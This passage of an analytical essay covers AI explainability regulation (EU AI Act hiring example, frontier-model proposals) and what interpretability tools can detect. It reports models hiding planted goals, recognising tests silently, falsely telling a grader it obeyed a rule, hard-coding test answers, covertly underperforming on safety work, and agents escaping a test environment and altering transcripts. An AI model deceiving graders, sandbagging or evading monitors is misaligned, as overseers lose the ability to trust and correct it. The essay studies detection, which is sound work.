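The software profiles people, so the provider cannot claim the exemption for low-risk uses. Before selling the software, the provider must set up risk and quality management, test the software, compile the technical documentation and write the instructions. The provider then carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently need an outside body to do this assessment.

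Under the procedure in *Annex VI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

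| Step | Who checks | Would the false reason come to light? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and documentation | Provider | Only if the provider tests the reasons as well as the scores |
| Conformity assessment | Provider | Not from comparing documents alone |
| Declaration, CE mark and registration | Provider | No |
| Everyday use | Employer | Unlikely, because the reason is plausible |
| Request under Article 86 | Applicant | Perhaps, if the applicant has plenty of experience |
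| Investigation | Authority | Yes, if it changes the inputs and reruns the model |

The provider could complete its part honestly and still miss that the tool gives a false reason for a score. Its test report might accurately state that the scores usually agree with recruiters' judgments and that the tool gives a reason for every applicant. The deployer would then pass the false reason on to the applicant under Article 86, believing it to be true.

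The chain could expose the error by changing one detail of the application at a time and scoring it again. Adding three years of supervisory experience raises the score from 62 to 63, while closing the employment gap instead raises it to 74, which is enough for an interview. This does not require seeing the model's weights, but the chain's contract must let it submit altered applications. The Act does not explicitly require the provider or the employer to run such a test.

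### Self-assessment and its critics

Critics of self-assessment can point out that the provider writes the explanation, decides how to test it and declares the result satisfactory. The provider has little reason to search for a fault its customers are unlikely to notice. Defenders can reply that the Act relies on inspections after a system goes on sale, as EU law does for many ordinary products.

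In those inspections, national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can obtain the documentation and training data and test the system. They can demand the source code if other methods are insufficient. Bodies that enforce equality law can request documents through these authorities and ask them to organise tests if the documents are not enough. If one company or group develops both the hiring system and the general-purpose model it is built on, the Commission's AI Office supervises the provider instead and can order it to give "access to, and explanations relating to" the system.

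But someone first has to suspect a problem. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to an authority. An applicant who receives a believable reason has no such grounds. The fault is easier to see across many applicants. Suppose that, among applicants with at least five years of supervisory experience, 120 of the 300 without an employment gap pass, but only 10 of the 100 with a gap do. Lack of experience is then unlikely to explain the difference.

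An investigator can check the reason given to one applicant only if the logs contain the original inputs, the model version, the score and the reason shown. Finding a pattern requires the same records for all applicants. A provider could keep less than this for a hiring system and argue that it has met Article 12. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short if an applicant takes longer to learn that others had the same experience.

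Assessment by an outside body would not by itself solve the problem. VDE notes that the Commission can extend such assessments to other high-risk systems. The notified bodies that carry them out can require further tests and, if other methods fail, gain access to the trained model. But they would assess a hiring system against the same articles, which contain no explicit test of fidelity. An independent assessor who checked only that the software displayed reasons would miss the fault, as the provider did.

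An authority could still act against a false explanation under the existing text. Article 14 requires that supervisors be able to "correctly interpret" the output, and a recruiter cannot interpret it correctly if it says "limited supervisory experience" when the real cause is an employment gap. This argument is untested because the duty does not yet apply. An employer that wants the protection sooner can require the provider by contract to test the stated reasons on altered applications and to keep full logs for as long as a rejected applicant can bring a discrimination claim.

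## What has been proposed for frontier models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and the 2026 proposals from Anthropic, OpenAI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would require tests for dangerous capabilities but mostly leave the methods open. None would make a developer pass an interpretability test before releasing a frontier model. Proposals that single out interpretability would have developers disclose how they use it, or have governments fund research on it. Most of these schemes cover models based on their capability or the computing power used to train them, whereas lending and device rules depend on what a system is used for.

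### A test before release

The closest thing to a proposed interpretability test is a future "brain scan" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thought it would probably find many kinds of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. A developer would scan the model, train it to correct the problems found, and scan it again. He thought such tests would likely become a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed its most capable models, such as those at AI Safety Level 4, a high tier in the company's safety policy.

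The main argument for examining a model's internals is that a deceptive model may behave well whenever people test it. Amodei compares relying on its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may tell you something but is obviously unreliable. Misuse is also hard to prevent because developers can discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, only by trying it.

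Even so, Amodei opposed legally requiring brain scans, because the methods were so undeveloped that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". Legislators would have had to decide which problems a scan must look for and how many it could miss, with no accepted method to base the answers on.

This position has a problem with timing. Amodei would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, which meant 2030 at the earliest. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Export controls on chips might give democracies a lead of a year or two, and they could use part of it to work on interpretability. Even a full two-year delay from 2027 would end in 2029, a year before that earliest date. Anthropic had a more ambitious goal of interpretability that could "reliably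 detect most model problems" by 2027.

### Disclosure

Amodei wanted the law to require companies to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, rather than to mandate a scan. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which were behaving more responsibly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offered compatible principles, based on "trust but verify", without backing any particular bill.

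California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have since passed laws that require developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, treats the three as sharing a common core. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", as quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). SB 53 does not single out interpretability. If the industry agreed on a test of model internals, developers would have to explain how they approached it, but the law would not require them to pass it.

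*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy fellow's paper for the Federation of American Scientists, says that Amodei's disclosure rule could help but probably wouldn't be enough to rank companies' efforts. If one company reports three interpretability analyses and another reports one, a reader can't tell whether the first company looked harder or the second ran ten and left out nine.

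In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) points out that the developer would write both the safety framework and the report on it, and would decide what to withhold. The blueprint's annual audit would test whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether the report was complete. Khan proposes filing an unredacted version with a regulator and appointing someone to settle disputes over redactions.

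### Research funding and government purchasing

The Federation of American Scientists memo would put the obligation on the US government instead. It argues that officials will soon want to use AI in military, intelligence and other high-stakes work, and may have to choose between deploying powerful systems nobody understands and falling behind. It recommends grants, prizes and tax credits for interpretability research, especially for work too risky or slow to attract commercial investment. Agencies would also sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, which would attack systems to find weaknesses and then use interpretability to help repair them.

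The memo's third recommendation is that agencies should prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses, by counting a lack of understanding as a cost. For example, an agency might receive bids of $10 million for an opaque system and $11 million for a more interpretable one. If the agency expected the opaque system to cost an extra $2 million because of faults that nobody could diagnose, the $11 million bid would be the better value.

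The $2 million is hard to justify. The memo concedes that it is currently hard to rank systems by interpretability, and suggests that NIST could start developing measures, although this might be premature. Until such measures exist, a supplier could win the preference with attractive but false explanations.

### Testing with the method left open

By June 2026 Amodei supported binding regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that disclosure suited 2023 and 2024, when the form of the risks was unclear and detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. The main evidence that this period had ended was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. He now wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory testing by a qualified third party and government power to block or reverse a release. The essay's proposals for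 regulation do not include the brain scan.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a system card with each significant new model and a risk report at least every six months.

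An independent evaluator would receive the unredacted report and access to the developer's most capable models, and would publish its own review. Anthropic proposes several enforcement options. In one, a government agency could fine a developer or block further releases if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. The agency might have to ask a court to impose these penalties.

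The framework contains no interpretability requirement. It is less specific here than Amodei's 2025 disclosure proposal, because developers under the framework would have to summarise their "testing methodologies and results" but not say whether they had examined the model's internals. An evaluator could still make internal evidence necessary in practice by reporting that it could not judge the risk of losing control without studying the model's internal activity. If the developer refused to allow this, the agency could find the evaluator's access insufficient.

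OpenAI would give the government less power. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. OpenAI wants developers to stay responsible for their releases and to be able to deploy improved versions without long delays. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. Khan observes that the evaluation requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to keep up with them.

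ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that the government write minimum standards and examine developers itself. In an emergency, officials could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Each developer would have to explain how it evaluates every listed risk "and why those techniques are sufficient". An examiner could therefore challenge a company that relied only on behavioural tests to rule out a failure too rare for those tests to detect. The regulator could also raise the standards when a developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard. If one company showed that a test of model internals worked, the regulator could require other companies to use it without needing a new law.

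Federal policy is less settled. Khan describes the White House's June 2026 executive order as focusing on voluntary review before release, but ARI reports that in practice the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, developers cannot know what evidence would satisfy officials.

A Republican and a Democrat in Congress have released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the 269-page draft's core provisions cover frontier models, cybersecurity and the displacement of state law. LawAI would welcome a similar bill that displaced less state law and gave federal authorities somewhat more power. Khan warns that, under a plan like OpenAI's, Congress could remove state disclosure duties like SB 53's, which are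 already in force, years before federal evaluators could replace them.

Khan also notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control. Anthropic, OpenAI and ARI would all require developers to assess it anyway. In 2025, Amodei objected to mandatory brain scans because it was unclear what the law should require. The same objection therefore applies to some of the testing Amodei now supports. One reply is that a law can require developers to assess a risk without prescribing how. This avoids writing a weak method into law, but it leaves an evaluator free to accept behavioural evidence that cannot settle the question.

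### The EU code of practice

The EU's code is a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, gives examples of evaluation methods. These include benchmarks, attempts to break the model's safeguards, studies of how much the model helps people do harm, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make faulty. Interpretability is not on the list, but providers may use other methods.

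Elsewhere the code comes closer to requiring internal evidence than the American proposals do. It says that evaluation teams, including independent external ones, should receive adequate access to the model. "As appropriate", this includes its activations (the numbers that make up its internal activity) and its gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output. A provider could argue that access to internals was not appropriate for a particular test, but an evaluator who wants that access can cite the code. The code also suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

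The code also lists a "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of systemic risk that providers must consider when identifying risks. Their evaluations must be at least "state of the art", which the code defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. If a test of model internals became the state of the art for detecting deception, signatories would have to match it, even without an amendment to the code. They would probably dispute when this had happened, since the code doesn't name anyone to decide it.

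Several provisions concern a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Providers should tell the EU's AI Office if a change makes this reasoning harder for people to read. Evaluators can use the reasoning to make their results more reliable, provided it represents the model's "inner workings". That condition is hard to check without other evidence of what the model computed.

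| Proposal | What it would require on interpretability | Who could stop a release under it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 essay | Disclosure of how developers use it | The developer |
| Federation of American Scientists | Public research funding, and a preference in high-stakes government purchases | The developer, though agencies could decline to buy |
| EU code (Future of Life Institute text) | Nothing specific, but access to internals "as appropriate" | The developer, which commits not to proceed if the risks are unacceptable |
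| Anthropic | Nothing specific | A government agency, perhaps only through a court |
| OpenAI | Nothing specific | The developer |
| ARI | Nothing specific, but a regulator could add it | The government, subject to court review |

### What companies have promised

Anthropic's safety policy used to attach firm conditions to higher capabilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Once a model passed a certain threshold for automating AI research, the company also had to write an "affirmative case". According to Anthropic's record of updates to the policy, this would identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how the company had reduced them.

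A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence need not come from inside the model, so requiring a safety case does not in itself require interpretability. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) outlined one argument based on mechanistic interpretability, another based on controls that would limit what a misaligned model could do, and a third based on the incentives in the model's training. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a practice version of an affirmative case for models already in use, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned autonomous actions to be "very low, but not fully negligible", and published an independent review by METR alongside the report.

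Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives two of the company's reasons. Anthropic expected to fall behind less careful competitors if it alone slowed down. The old thresholds also gave it a motive not to declare that a model had crossed one, because that could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and risk reports with external review.

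In the roadmap, Anthropic committed to assessing by 1 October 2026 whether its models' behaviour matched its published principles. It aimed to use interpretability to give "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company had high confidence in the other parts of this goal but only moderate confidence in the interpretability part. It warned that interpretability work on a new model might not be finished by the release date.

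On 19 October Anthropic (2026) retired the goal while it considered which goals would do most for alignment. It reported that all its recent system cards had included interpretability evidence, but that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. Including such evidence is easier than meeting the original goal, and Anthropic does not say in the update whether interpretability revealed anything that behavioural tests had missed. It has promised to propose, by 15 December 2026, ways for governments to support deeper access for independent evaluators, who might be able to answer that question.

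### Capability tiers and use tiers

Under the EU code, providers must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities, so that the provider plans for it in advance. In METR's example for cyberattacks, a model reaches the tier when it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The provider would need strong protection against theft before developing such a model, and identity checks for anyone using its advanced hacking abilities before releasing it.

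Computing power is a cruder measure, and the choice of threshold affects which developers are covered. ARI would cover developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. A start-up might train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, spend $200 million of its $800 million research budget on training, and earn $300 million a year. ARI's scheme would cover it, but Anthropic's would not. Only Anthropic's scheme would cover a company with $1 billion in AI revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

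The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter assumed that its duties would fall on 5 to 15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. More efficient training also lets smaller models catch up with larger ones. The chairs suggest exploring thresholds that account for capabilities, and ARI wants the regulator to eventually adopt such a definition.

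Grading a general-purpose model by use alone misses some of the worst risks. Suppose a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, but a company offers it as a tool for drafting emails. The declared use is harmless, but a customer could ask the model for an attack, or a thief could copy its weights. The developer's staff may also give it access to important systems before it has any customers. A capability tier covers all of these cases if the rule applies to internal use, as ARI's would. A test required only before public release would come too late to address internal use before then.

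Grading by capability alone fails in the opposite case, where a weak model is used for high-stakes decisions. A small model that scores loan applications would fall below every frontier threshold, yet its errors could cause thousands of people to be wrongly refused loans. If a lender used a frontier model for the same job, applicants would not learn why they had been refused from a safety report on cyberattacks and biological weapons. A general-purpose model therefore needs a capability grade to set the developer's duties and a use grade to set each deployer's.

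The two grades cannot be entirely separate, because tools and safeguards change what a model can do. OpenAI wants risk assessments to reflect how a model is deployed, and wants agencies to buy only systems that evaluators have assessed together with their safeguards. The EU code applies to models rather than systems, but it also directs providers to consider the software around a model, and to update their reports if further training or new tools change its capabilities. An examination of a model's internals would also have to consider the surrounding software and be updated after such changes, since a result from the original model may not hold for a version that a hospital has retrained.

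Of the five kinds of depth, internal evidence best suits a capability tier. It concerns the model itself, so the developer can gather it once, before anyone has chosen a use, and share the results with deployers. Decision reasons depend on the particular applicant or patient, so it makes more sense to tie them to the use. But a higher capability tier does not automatically require deeper evidence. In METR's example, it requires tighter security and identity checks, and a rule-maker who also wanted internal evidence would have to add that requirement to the tier.

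## What interpretability tools can establish about a frontier model

An evaluator with access to a frontier model's internals can look for evidence that a particular concept or intermediate result influenced an answer. Developers have used such evidence to trace a fault to bad training data and to detect that a model recognised a test without saying so. Nobody can yet use it to show that a model has no hidden defect. In a 2026 experiment with 56 deliberately flawed models, tools that read internal activity found fewer of the flaws than the best tools that only prompted the model.

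### The tools and the claims they support

Most of these tools work on activations, the numbers that each layer of a network computes for each token (a word or part of one).

| Tool | Output | Claim it can support | How to check the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one chosen property | The activations carry information about this property | Score new examples unlike those used to build the probe |
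| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features with labels | This concept is active at this point in the text | Test the label on new text, then suppress the feature |
| Circuit tracing | A graph of the features that influenced an answer | This intermediate result led to this answer | Change the intermediate result and see whether the answer follows |
| Steering | The model's behaviour after researchers alter its activations | This pattern can affect this behaviour | Compare with a random alteration of the same size |
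| Activation oracle | An answer to a question about the activations | A hypothesis to test | Ask questions with known answers, and reword them |
| Natural language autoencoder | A short description of the activations | A hypothesis to test | Compare with the text and other tools, or edit the description and steer with it |

To build a probe for deception, researchers could record a model's activations while it gives 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive answers. They would then fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for the deceptive answers and low for the honest ones. The same weighted sum gives any new answer a deception score. Probes take little compute to run, but a probe may detect something that merely accompanies deception in the examples. If all the deceptive answers came from role-play, the probe might detect role-play. A high score also doesn't show that the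 model uses the information the probe detects.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers do not need to choose a property in advance. They usually label a feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest, so a label such as "AI regulation" is a guess about what those passages have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) warns that these dictionaries can have unpredictable gaps, so a concept can influence the model without appearing in the list of features.

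Circuit tracing links a model's features into a graph of how it produced one answer. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The graph showed that it had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it called the tool, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's output. An evaluator who saw only the transcript could not have told whether the model worked out its answer before or after seeing the tool's result.

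To steer a model, researchers often record its activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one that says the model is being tested and one that doesn't. They then add or subtract the difference between the two sets of activations while the model runs. If this changes the model's behaviour more than a random alteration does, that pattern of activations can affect the behaviour. The model may still rely on something else when it isn't being steered.

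### Putting internal activity into words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that people still have to interpret the complex outputs of tools such as sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing. Two newer kinds of tool produce ordinary sentences.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Its answers depend on how the question is worded. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded their questions slightly, the oracles' test scores rose or fell by up to 10%. The oracles also confidently made up answers. An assessor who asks whether a model is being deceptive has already suggested an answer that the oracle can elaborate on.

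A natural language autoencoder describes the activations without a question. It consists of two further copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the rebuilt numbers as accurate as possible, which they measure as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

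A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions missed between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation, which could include what an assessor most needs to know.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true statements. The descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more often true. The researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, because they had no comparable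 record of the model's reasoning to check against.

To check a claim about reasoning, the researchers edited a description of the model's activations and converted the change back into activations. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 received a request for an odd number along with a hidden instruction that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random alteration. The edit contained neither the word "odd" nor any number, so this is fairly good evidence that the description captured something the model used to choose its answer.

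Steering doesn't always confirm a description so clearly. When the researchers replaced a rabbit with a mouse in a description of a planned rhyme, the model changed its poem only about half the time.

The tools are also changing quickly. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, another way to read out the concepts at a model's intermediate layers, had an improved version by October 2026. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found that the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. A provider that reports a result from one of these tools should therefore give the tool's version as well as its name.

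### Finding a planted goal

In 2025 Anthropic held an auditing game to see whether investigators could find a goal that researchers had deliberately given a model. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained partly on documents about an invented academic study. The study described 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The preferences ranged from harmless ones, such as liking chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor.

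The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide this. They used the other five to check whether it had learned the general goal of pleasing reward models, and it acted on those five too.

Researchers planted a goal in a model, and four teams investigated the model without knowing what the goal was or how it had been planted. Three teams could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal itself, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the goal.

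The result supports giving auditors deep access, but it doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a later experiment that used AI agents as the investigators. Agents with a sparse autoencoder succeeded when the autoencoder's training data included the documents about the invented study, and failed when it didn't. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search those documents.

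Natural language autoencoders did better when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the investigation with agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some agents identified the goal without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations and found the behaviour labelled as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

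That success depended on which layer the researchers studied. An autoencoder trained near the middle of the network revealed the goal, while one trained two-thirds of the way through revealed only individual preferences, not the goal behind them. The agents also didn't find significantly more of the individual preferences with the autoencoder than without it. When they had only the first part of the training data, which contained the invented study, they found the goal so quickly with a plain text search that the autoencoder added nothing.

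### Detection rates in AuditBench

A test on one planted goal cannot show how often a tool works. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 flawed models for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each one in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Models trained on documents had confessed in about half of the test prompts before this step, according to the team's summary of the work, and did so in about 2% after the stronger method.

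An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. In every run, it could chat with the model and submitted up to ten guesses at the end. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
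| Many generated prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings that the model must use for its own answers | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods did not require access to the model's internals. Making the model continue plain text or write the user's messages takes it out of its assistant role, so it may reveal what it hides in that role. One model, for example, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the investigator made it write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then posed as such a user and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs, across two versions of the model. None of the tools that examine or alter activations helped uncover this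 behaviour.

Those tools did help with some models. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, though two of the prompting methods reached 15. For models with document training and the weaker concealment, the success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% across five internal tools. With the stronger concealment, the investigator did slightly worse with the internal tools than with chat alone.

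The investigator sometimes had the right evidence and didn't use it. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, the sparse autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering did more damage, because it made models report faults they did not have, which the investigator then pursued. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model by late 2026 standards, so a more capable one might get more from the same tools.

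Detection also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. A provider that quotes a single detection rate could have tested only on easy cases.

Prompting will not always be enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a different auditing game, in which investigators with only black-box access failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

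### What developers have found in their own models

The planted defects ensure that there is something for a tool to find. When researchers study a model in development, they more often start with behaviour they can already see and use the tools to explain it.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five such conversations and found that the activations represented the language of the reply long before the model started writing in it. In one conversation, an autoencoder's descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian before the user had written "vodka", the most obvious cue. This suggested that the model was inferring the user's native language from weak clues. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left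 the answer in the original language. These examples confirmed the explanation without relying on the autoencoder's descriptions.

System cards have also reported evidence that models recognise tests. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that a scenario looked like a test. When Anthropic reran the evaluations using steering to suppress the internal patterns associated with being tested, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that the original results were too favourable. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used this case to argue for simple methods in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, because simple steering had worked better than more complex techniques.

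Opus 4.6 could recognise a test without mentioning it. The researchers took descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and marked the transcript if any description referred to a test. They marked more than 5% of the transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. They also marked two of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the 95% interval for the true rate of marked coding sessions is about 1% to 14%.

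The researchers could not observe what the model believed, so they checked whether their measure changed as expected. It usually fell when they rewrote the test questions to look more like real requests. It also rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away. This shows that the measure tracks awareness of testing, but not how much awareness there is, so a result of 20% doesn't mean that the model recognised a fifth of the tests.

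The method can also miss awareness that the model puts in writing. One evaluation tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it, after it learns that the engineer is having an affair. The model wrote of suspecting a test more often than the autoencoder detected any suspicion. One reason was that the method sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

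The autoencoder helped reveal an attempt by Claude Mythos Preview to mislead a grader. The instructions for a programming task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. The model used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The code alone showed that the statement was false. Descriptions of the activations also indicated that the model was reasoning about a grader and treating the line as a way to mislead it, although the model had not written any such reasoning.

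Investigators cannot always examine a model's internals. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated on site for six days, mainly by reading about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that METR's report never mentions activations or interpretability, and that METR could not query the main model involved. The agents had made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. Activations would have been a useful second source if anyone had recorded them or kept the model available.

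### Doubts among the researchers

Some of the strongest evidence against relying on interpretability tools comes from people who build them. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported that sparse autoencoders had not helped with the practical task of recognising harmful intent in users' messages. Probes built on autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes when the messages differed from the training examples. This result counts against sparse autoencoders but not interpretability tools in general, since the ordinary probes also read the model's activations.

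The team then moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It would instead choose specific safety problems and measure its progress on tasks with testable results. They wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted in Henry), such as those of AI agents that work through long chains of reasoning.

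Nanda also argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deception in advanced models. Current tools leave part of a network's activity unexplained, so when a search finds nothing, the model may be honest or the deception may lie in the unexplained part. Nanda expected behavioural tests to fall short too, and recommended using both so that a deceptive model would have to get past several imperfect checks. On this argument, a release decision should take internal evidence into account but not depend on it alone.

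Anthropic's team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team was now concentrating on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Putting activations into words had gone better than trying to explain a model's mechanisms completely, which had proved difficult. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that put activations into words, but Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

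Lindsey also said that the need for interpretability tools is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. People who read only its text therefore see less of how it reached an answer. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. In November 2026, OpenAI also reported that its monitors had mostly missed a model covertly doing worse work on safety research.

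Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, though it acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report in an outside review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the overall evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

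Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked the company's argument but did not repeat its tests. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

### How much a clean scan should reassure

Suppose an assessor scans a model for a hidden defect and finds nothing. The chance that the model has a defect anyway depends on the chance of a defect before the scan (10% in this illustration), the share of defects that the scan detects (75%), and the share of sound models that it wrongly flags (5%).

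Among 10,000 such models, 1,000 would have a defect and 9,000 would not.

| | Scan raises an alarm | Scan is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 models with a defect | 750 | 250 |
| 9,000 sound models | 450 | 8,550 |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 |

Of the 8,800 models with a clean scan, 250 have a defect, which is about 2.8%. The scan has therefore reduced the chance of a defect from 10% to 2.8%. With *p* as the earlier chance, *d* as the detection rate and *f* as the false alarm rate, the general formula is

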